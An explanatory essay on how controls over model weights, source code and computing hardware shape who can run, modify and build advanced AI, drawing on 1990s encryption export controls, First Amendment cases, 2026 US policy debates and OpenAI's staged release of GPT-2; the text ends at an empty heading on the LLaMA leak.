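# Weights, source code and hardware: which controls decide who can use and build advanced AI

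## What weights, source code and computing power each make possible

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or coding assistant is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Companies and governments have tried to limit who can use the most capable models and who can build new ones. Some fear that a model will help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Others want to keep a lead over a military or commercial rival. A restriction has to control access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training), the source code and expertise used to build it, or the computing hardware it needs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and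 sell access over the internet, while other developers, many of them Chinese, publish weights for anyone to download.

Restrictions on weights, source code and computing power stop different people from doing different things. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can use the model without the code that trained it. A rival laboratory doesn't need those weights to build a comparable model if it has good engineers and enough chips.

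### The parts of a model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out random. In training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its guess at each next token with the token that really came next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of tokens the numbers have settled into the model's weights. ("Weights" and "parameters" mean nearly the same thing; people tend to count parameters and to publish or steal weights.)

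Weights are files of numbers that do nothing until a program uses them. Inference code loads the weights and does the arithmetic that produces an answer. Free inference programs are easy to find for models with public weights. Training code has a harder job, which is to prepare the data, spread the work over thousands of chips and keep adjusting the parameters for weeks or months. A company usually also has product code, which runs the app, the login and the tools that a coding assistant uses to edit files. A report that a company's "source code" has leaked could refer to any of these, and a leak of product code alone does not give anyone the model.

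Training also takes know-how that may not be recorded in any file, such as how to mix different kinds of data or what to do when a run goes wrong after several weeks. Some of this know-how becomes public. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the results to work out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. Other researchers published a corrected method two years later. Leading companies have since disclosed less about their methods.

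Compute, finally, is the hardware and the amount of calculation it delivers. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number.

### Running, modifying and developing

Running a model means operating it without modifying it, which requires the weights, inference code and a machine with enough memory. Hosted access lets people use a model without possessing it. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI runs the model for them on its own machines and its own terms.

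Modifying a model means changing its behaviour through further training, or fine-tuning. This also requires the weights, along with fairly simple training code, some example data and a small fraction of the original compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning with little compute can change a model's behaviour a good deal and can make it less safe. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore try to train away the developer's safeguards.

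Developing a model means training one from scratch that is comparable to an existing model or better. This requires training code, data, skilled people and a great deal of compute, but not the existing model's weights.

European law makes a similar distinction. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, developers of open-source models are exempt from some duties if, among other conditions, they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) call for publication in a form that "enables access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". The required material lets others run and modify the model, but it doesn't include training data or training code, so a model can qualify without giving anyone the means to build its successor.

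### Three formulas and a worked example

Memory is the first hurdle for anyone who wants to run a model:

**bytes of memory for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, as an example. Each of its 80 layers takes 1.75 gigabytes (GB), for a total of 140 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts that to a quarter but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

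The second formula concerns the arithmetic of producing text:

**FLOP per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters**

*CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a code-writing model, derives the 2 from the one multiplication and one addition that each weight takes part in per token. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, unlike dense models, which use all of them. A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic as a result, but it still needs memory for every parameter. This is why running the Chinese model Kimi K3 takes a data centre, even though its weights are free to download.

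Training costs three times as much per token:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Each training token first passes forward through the model, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. A backward pass then calculates how the error would change with each weight and with the inputs to each layer. This takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Kaplan and colleagues published this estimate, and the European Commission now offers it to developers who must work out whether a model crosses a legal threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

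The weights of a dense model with 100 billion parameters fill 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 50 GB at 4 bits. Generating a 1,000-token answer, somewhat longer than a page of print, takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training the model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30 billion times as much. This ratio is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens in the answer, so it doesn't depend on the size of the model.

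The European Commission lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 GB of memory, and assumes that a training run achieves half of that. At half the peak, one chip could do the arithmetic for the answer in 0.4 seconds. The training run would take about 3.4 million chip-hours, or 140 days on 1,000 chips. It would cost nearly $7 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that Erdil assumes. The weights fit on three H100s at 16 bits and on one at 4 bits, with some memory left over for the text in progress.

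| | What it takes besides compute | Compute for the 100-billion-parameter example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Weights, inference code | One to three H100s; 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per 1,000-token answer |
| Modify | Weights, simple training code, some data | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to fine-tune on 100 million tokens, plus extra memory |
| Develop | Training code, know-how, trillions of tokens of data | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final training run, plus experiments |

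The formulas are approximations. The rule of 2 leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their models mostly read 1,024 tokens at a time. In a 100-billion-parameter model of conventional shape, with 80 layers, the omitted computation equals the counted computation at roughly 120,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. For an assistant working through very long documents, the formula may therefore be off by a factor of two or more, which is still small compared with a ratio of 30 billion.

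### Why one copy is cheap and a service is not

A single user of the example model leaves most of the hardware's computing power unused. To produce each token, the chips must read all 200 GB of weights from memory, and an H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. Three H100s therefore need about 20 seconds to read the weights for 1,000 tokens, and their arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time. Erdil shows that a provider can avoid this by handling many requests together. The provider reads the weights once for all of them and loses no speed until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at about 300 simultaneous requests on an H100 at 16 bits. A company with many customers can therefore serve each of them far more cheaply than they could serve themselves, which is one reason people pay for hosted access even to models they could download.

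Serving all the customers together, though, takes a lot of computing power. By late October 2026, outside programs were sending Google's models nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). If the example model handled that traffic, it would use as much computation every 16 hours or so as its whole training run did, and would keep more than 200,000 H100s busy at half their peak. Google's own models will differ in size, but computing needs of roughly this scale explain why a thief with a stolen copy of the weights could run the model but not replace Google.

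Development also costs more than the third formula suggests. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists what comes before the run that produces a named model: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and whole models that the company never releases. According to the research group Epoch AI, media reports suggest that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. The European Commission tells developers that they may leave such exploratory research out of their estimates, since it improves the model only through what people learn from it. That rule is reasonable for measuring a model, but a newcomer has to budget for more than the final run. Someone who has already learned what the experiments would teach, from publications or a previous employer, can avoid part of the expense. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's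 commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion of compute, compared with $7 million in the example.

### Weights, code and chips as objects of control

Weights and code are information. Copying them costs almost nothing, the owner may not notice that a copy exists, and 200 GB fits on a pocket-sized drive. For the same reason, publication cannot be undone. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, favours open weights but concedes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that a developer cannot withdraw every copy of a published model or monitor what people do with it. Know-how is even harder to control, because people take it with them when they leave, and free societies rightly limit how far anyone can govern where people work and what they discuss.

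Chips differ from weights and source code because a chip running one person's calculation is not available for another's. Officials can count chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Very few firms can make advanced chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built. Nvidia then had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

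The same nineteen researchers, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, used these facts to build the early case for governing AI through compute. They scored each ingredient of AI on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect it, whether someone can exclude others from it, how well it can be measured, and how concentrated its supply is. Compute scored high on all four. A trained model scored low on detection and measurement, medium on exclusion and high on concentration, since few organisations produce leading models. In their view, compute could therefore help a government see who is building what, steer resources towards uses it favours, and enforce its rules. They also argued that rules on the use of models would not be enough by themselves. One copy runs on so little hardware that nobody can find every copy, so a government worried about the most severe dangers has to act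 while the model is still in training.

The worked example supports the paper's argument about development, but offers much less support on the other two activities. Rules can plausibly catch development that uses 3.4 million chip-hours, but they will not catch someone running a model on three chips. The paper acknowledges this limit for small deployments of models with public weights. It also lists other weak points, including dangerous narrow models that need little compute, better algorithms, and chips that reach forbidden buyers.

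Critics have since challenged these points. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that a policy built around huge, visible training runs would miss small, hidden, decentralised and open-weight models, especially as the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute became the favourite measure of advanced AI partly because it suits export-control agencies, which already know how to inspect and license shipments. That criticism applies more to compute thresholds than to controls on chips, because total FLOP is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but a laboratory still needs chips to train a large model.

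The concentration of chipmaking also has limits as an argument for controlling hardware. Many firms own AI chips, even though few make them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A government that can deny chips to a reckless laboratory can also deny them to a competitor or critic. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses this danger, which Sastry and colleagues had already acknowledged.

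In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that controls based on what a particular model can do become less effective as more ability comes from outside the model. Such controls include tests before release, guards on the model's weights and training to refuse dangerous requests. One outside source of ability is extra computation at the time of use, where a model reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and combines them. In one experiment they cite, such a method brought an open model with 4 billion parameters level with larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. At 4 bits per parameter, the small model's weights take up 2 GB, which fits on a phone. Another source is the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously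 unknown security flaw. Once people know how to build such a system, that knowledge spreads freely. The third source is restricted material, such as a government's classified list of software flaws, which the model's developer could not use in its tests because it never had the material.

In the example model, a thousand attempts at the same answer use 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a thirty-millionth of the training run, so a limit on training does nothing to stop them. The paper acknowledges that most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and that the underlying model still does much to limit what a system can achieve. But more people can reach dangerous results as the minimum level of capability rises, so the paper proposes adding rules for systems, organisations, agents and cloud providers to control of the model. It also acknowledges that monitoring in the cloud faces unsolved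 legal and technical problems. The argument for these additions seems sound, though equal performance on benchmarks is weaker evidence than equal performance in real work. The argument also gives chips a second role, because people with more compute can get more out of the same weights.

### Legal control and practical control

Control over weights, source code or computing power can be legal or practical. Legal control is the right to forbid an action or punish it afterwards. A copyright licence can rule out certain uses, trade-secret law lets a company sue someone who steals its secrets, and an export rule can require a government's permission before a transfer. Practical control is the ability to prevent the action. It comes from holding the only copy and keeping it secure, or from scarcity, as when even rich companies wait months for chips.

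Legal rights over a model and practical control of it often don't go together. A developer that publishes weights under a licence against military use can sue those who break the licence but has no way to prevent them from doing so. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can refuse a customer without relying on the law, but it loses exclusive control if the weights are stolen. It would still have its legal rights, though they may be of little use against a thief in another country. Intellectual property, contracts and criminal law are the main tools against unauthorised copying, and Sastry and colleagues judge them far from perfectly effective, especially across borders. They also worry that such rules will put people who obey the law at a disadvantage to those who ignore it.

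Governments also have much less control over chips after a sale, when the buyer has custody, than while the chips are in a domestic warehouse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that American chip controls rely on the ability to check who uses a chip and for what, to detect diversion through third countries, and to keep barred parties from renting equivalent compute or assembling it from weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. American export law has since moved from chips to weights and then to models, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces. A government can use a licence requirement to hold chips at the port, or to make a company turn away foreign customers while the weights stay on its servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

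## Encryption source code in the 1990s, and whether publishing weights can be restricted

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed most strong encryption as a munition, under the same regulations as missiles and tanks, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials wanted to stop foreign governments, terrorists and criminals from adopting codes that the National Security Agency (NSA) couldn't break. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. But people abroad could download any program posted on the internet, so in practice the export rules also restricted publishing.

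### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files. Friends put it on American bulletin boards and internet newsgroups, and copies soon turned up abroad. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped write version 2.0, which was released from outside the United States in September 1992 and used a cipher designed in Switzerland. Within about 15 months, foreigners could run PGP, modify it and develop new versions. Customs investigators opened a criminal case against Zimmermann in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him, and by then they had no way to recall the program.

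People could also get around the rules by printing the code, because the government didn't treat books as munitions. The same code on a disk would have needed a licence. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. In 1997 PGP's supporters took more than 6,000 printed pages of version 5's code to Europe, where volunteers scanned them, corrected the errors and released an international edition.

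Once the code had been released, nothing else prevented people from using it. Encryption takes very little computing power, so any personal computer on sale abroad could run PGP. Writing a rival program was also easy, because the underlying mathematics had been in academic journals since the 1970s. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

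In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to create a hardware control by proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while federal agencies kept a copy of each chip's key. Clipper failed. Nobody had to buy it, and people who wanted privacy from the government already had free software that ran on their own computers.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three Americans challenged the export rules in court. They argued that source code is a form of writing, and that requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that American courts distrust most.

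Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed at the back. Officials told him that he could export the book freely, but that a floppy disk holding the same code was a munition. He sued, and in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) a federal judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed that the code was speech but upheld the rule because the government was regulating what the disk could do rather than the ideas on it. He also held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belongs on the munitions list. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after President Clinton had moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and the case never produced a final ruling on the speech question.

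Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He challenged the government's licensing scheme for encryption and won in the district court. He won again in May 1999, when a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no court review. The majority stressed that they were not calling all software expressive. Four months later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before they could, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

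Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. He lost his challenge to the export rules in the district court, but in *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000) the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court said the government may still regulate what code does if the rule survives intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test. It didn't apply that test to the export rules, which had changed by then, and sent the case back to the district court.

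These cases left the right to publish code largely unsettled, although people often remember them as having established it. The broadest ruling, *Bernstein*, has no force as precedent, and while *Junger* does, the court in that case held that source code is protected without deciding how much regulation the protection rules out.

### What the controls achieved

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. They had much more effect on ordinary products, because companies such as Netscape, Microsoft and Lotus had sales to lose and obeyed the law. The government readily approved exports of software with 40-bit keys, so Netscape shipped its web browser in a 128-bit American edition and a 40-bit international one. Many Americans ended up with the weaker edition too, because it was easier to get.

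A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find one in three and a half hours. An intelligence agency could therefore read traffic from the export edition. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken the same machines about 10²³ years. Under a deal Lotus made for its Notes software, foreign customers got 64-bit keys, but the program encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could recover them, which left the agency with 40 to guess.

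Many web servers still supported weak, export-grade encryption after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers showed with two attacks, named FREAK and Logjam, that an eavesdropper could trick many of these servers into using it.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption. Companies could sell mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online after emailing the department its web address, as long as they didn't knowingly send it to a few embargoed countries. Software companies had lobbied for the change for years, pointing out that foreign rivals were selling products that American companies weren't allowed to export.

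For about a decade, the government slowed the spread of strong encryption to people who used whatever came with their software. This is a real achievement if the aim is to read a lot of ordinary traffic. But a similar slowdown would do little to keep a weapon from a small number of capable and motivated people, because people like that were the first to get PGP.

### Where weights differ

Nobody can recall PGP or a model's weights once they are published, but weights are much harder to replace. A competent programmer abroad could write a working encryption program after reading a paper, but a paper on a language model isn't enough to produce its weights. Someone has to train the model, which cost nearly $7 million for the final run alone in the previous section's example. A rule that stopped the few companies able to build the most capable models from publishing the weights would therefore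 withhold something scarce, until someone elsewhere published an equivalent.

Hardware is a second barrier to using the largest open models, though it is less useful against someone who can rent computers by the hour from a company that doesn't ask what they are for. Models small enough for a phone are much like PGP, because most people who have a copy can run it on a device they already own.

Defenders of open weights think weights are no longer scarce. *Just Security*'s "Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory" reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that developers have built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen family. If American companies stopped publishing, the essay argues, the world's developers would build on Chinese models instead, and China's progress would not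 slow. The same argument about foreign rivals won in 2000. It is strong for models like those people can already download, but it doesn't apply to a model with a dangerous ability that no published model has, which is when a government would most want to act.

### Are weights speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that source code is a poor precedent because programmers use it to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A trained reader can follow a printed page of PGP's source code, but no reader could follow any of the 80 million pages needed to print the weights of the 100-billion-parameter example model, at four characters per parameter and 5,000 characters per page.

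The argument for protecting weights as speech doesn't depend on anyone reading them. One essay on the legal site Lawfare calls language models "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. On that view, a restriction must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available, and few laws do. The essay acknowledges that its premise is contestable. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, treats a developer's training choices as a form of editorial control, like a newspaper's choice of articles. He mostly argues against rules about what a chatbot may tell people, such as bans on AI companions for minors.

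Barthold's comparison works well against a law that told developers which opinions their models should express, but less well against a rule triggered by a model's ability to help someone make a virus, because the government's concern there is what the file does when someone runs it. Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about that kind of rule. Even so, source code remained protected in *Junger*, though its function lowered the level of scrutiny, and a cautious legislator would plan for a court to treat weights the same way.

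### What intermediate scrutiny would ask

To pass intermediate scrutiny, a rule must further an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden much more speech than that interest requires. The *Junger* court, following the Supreme Court, added that the government must show that the harms it cites are real and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially.

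Preventing biological attacks is clearly an important government interest. A licensing rule based on tests of dangerous capabilities would also have little to do with expression, whereas a ban on Chinese models because of their political answers would invite strict scrutiny. The government would find it harder to prove that the rule reduced the danger, especially if it blocked an American copy when equally capable weights were already on a foreign website. The tailoring requirement would be easier to meet if the rule covered only the most capable models and exempted the small ones that universities and startups publish.

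*Lawfare's AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies a test of this kind to a safety bill that would have stopped developers from creating and distributing models with hazardous capabilities. It concludes that the bill would survive a First Amendment challenge, and notes that courts have upheld restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court accepted that code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic and thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

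A licence raises a further problem, because it requires permission before publication. The panel in *Bernstein* rejected the rule mainly for this reason. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. These could resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a decision within a short fixed time, prompt review by a judge, and that the censor bear the burden of going to court. Since 2002 the Court has required less of permit rules that don't depend on content, though officials must still follow standards definite enough for a court to check.

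Vagle's approach looks like a sensible precaution. If weights turned out to be speech, deadlines and appeals could keep the whole system from being struck down, and if not, they would burden a regulator little. The deadline is the hard part, because testing a model for dangerous abilities can take longer than reviewing a film. A regulator who must decide in a few weeks may have to approve a model that nobody understands yet.

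### What a ban could reach

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on whom the ban binds. A ban on publication binds the developer, and can work if the developer is within reach of American courts and hasn't yet published the weights. A ban on distribution binds sites such as Hugging Face, which would comply, but copies would remain on other sites and private drives. A ban on use binds law-abiding companies but does very little to stop a criminal with a copy at home. A ban would also show countries that have built public services on open models that Washington could cut off future releases, which would give them a reason to look for models elsewhere.

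*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Judging by the encryption controls of the 1990s, one chokepoint is before release, while the developer holds the only copies. After release, the remaining controls are mostly on hardware. A government can still restrict the chips that a developer needs for its next model or that a user needs to run a very large one. In July 2026 the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms named on it, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). A listing could make those companies' future work harder, but existing copies of their models would remain in circulation. Beijing was also considering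 limits on exports of Chinese models.

An earlier essay in Just Security predicted that export controls on open models would be porous, and favored basing each model's release on its risk. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* proposes a version of this, in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how open a model should be, on a tiered scale. It also found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should publish advanced models. Without one, a tiered system would give officials the kind of discretion that the *Bernstein* panel objected to.

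### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Reports that officials might ban Chinese open models prompted Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed it by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Google and Meta are also on the list, but Anthropic is not.

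The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Customers can also keep their data in-house and avoid depending on one provider. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that many outside researchers will find flaws a closed company might miss. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to confuse ordinary distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, with theft.

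Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He agreed about access, competition and customer control, and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning use by American businesses would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful models and keeps them secret. It would also not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He called instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

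Amodei's real disagreement with the letter is over whether wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence takes years even in the best case. The letter's reasoning comes from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can send a patch to millions of machines within days. No one can protect a population from a virus that fast. His objection seems right for biology, and the letter doesn't answer it, since it discusses attack and defence only in terms of cybersecurity. The letter's case is considerably stronger for software.

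Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips or rent out computers, and free models bring them customers. Free models compete with the hosted access that Anthropic sells. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Amodei acknowledges that testing has to be global to be effective, so his proposal needs China's agreement. He thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, where it shares America's interests. Until it does, American developers would have to test their models, while a Chinese laboratory could publish an untested one for Americans to download.

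In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. That is hard to reconcile with the July statement.

### Rules and bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that bans publishing weights or requires a license to do so, and American export rules generally exempt software that is already public. The closest thing to a restriction now in force is the Trump administration's arrangement for reviewing advanced models before release. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration has not published the framework and that it is unclear which models the framework covers. An American developer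 with a very capable open model therefore can't look up whether it needs permission to publish.

Several bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Status | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | New in early December | Developers of advanced models need approval before release |
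| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised text | Evaluations and power to block; the least prescriptive of the three |
| Senate negotiators' draft | In negotiation in September | A duty of care for AI firms and power to block unsafe models; would override state AI laws |
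| Bill to promote American open models | Moving through Congress in September | No block on publication; publicity about the risks of Chinese models |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft, and *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes the bill on American open models. If Congress passed both, it would encourage developers to publish weights while giving officials the power to stop them.

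None of these proposals bans open weights as a category. MONITOR comes closest to the encryption rules of the 1990s, because it requires permission before release, and publishing weights counts as release unless the law exempts it. The SAFE AI Act would affect open and hosted models very differently in practice, though its announcement, *Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation (2026)*, doesn't mention open weights. An emergency order can make a company switch off a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but the same order against a published model would come after people had downloaded it, so only the checks before release can do much for open weights.

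An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that federal risk review should cover open models because the harm is foreseeable, whatever business decision a company makes about its weights. But on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

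The administration's own framework may reach a court before any of the bills becomes law. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The suit concerns disclosure, not free speech. But if a developer ever challenges a refusal, a judge who regards weights as speech will want to know what standard the officials applied, and an unpublished standard would be hard to defend.

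## GPT-2 and LLaMA: weights withheld and weights leaked

AI companies had to decide what to publish long before any legislator proposed a licence. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent English, but withheld the weights. Four years later Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a much more capable family of models, to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone leaked them online. Both companies had published papers on their methods, but an outsider could train something like GPT-2 with about $50,000 of computing, while the final training run for the largest LLaMA model would have cost about $2 million.

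### OpenAI's staged release

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the dataset, the training code or the full model's weights, because people might use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters instead. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped the limited release would reduce how many did so straight away and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

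The company then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the full model was rated only slightly more credible than the 774-million version. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss misusing GPT-2 but had no strong evidence that anyone had done it.

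Before then, in August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own version of the full-size, 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explain that they rebuilt the dataset from the description in OpenAI's paper, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They adapted the published training code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. The training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated the computing. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the test datasets, although they never learned exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data.

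By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several organisations with similar models chose not to publish the largest ones. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his replication and changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's decision kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months, partly because others who could have released one sooner did not.

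In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the model anyway. They thought the staged release had mostly affected attackers with low or moderate skill, much as the encryption export rules had mostly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. They also admitted that before the announcement OpenAI hadn't known how close other laboratories were, so it could not reliably predict how much time it would gain.

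GPT-2 is good evidence that withholding weights causes little delay when the method is public and training is cheap. It is much weaker evidence about whether a short delay is worthwhile, because GPT-2 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. Training GPT-2 also kept getting cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest version from scratch with a free program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. That July, Karpathy trained a full-size version in a day for $672.

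### The LLaMA leak

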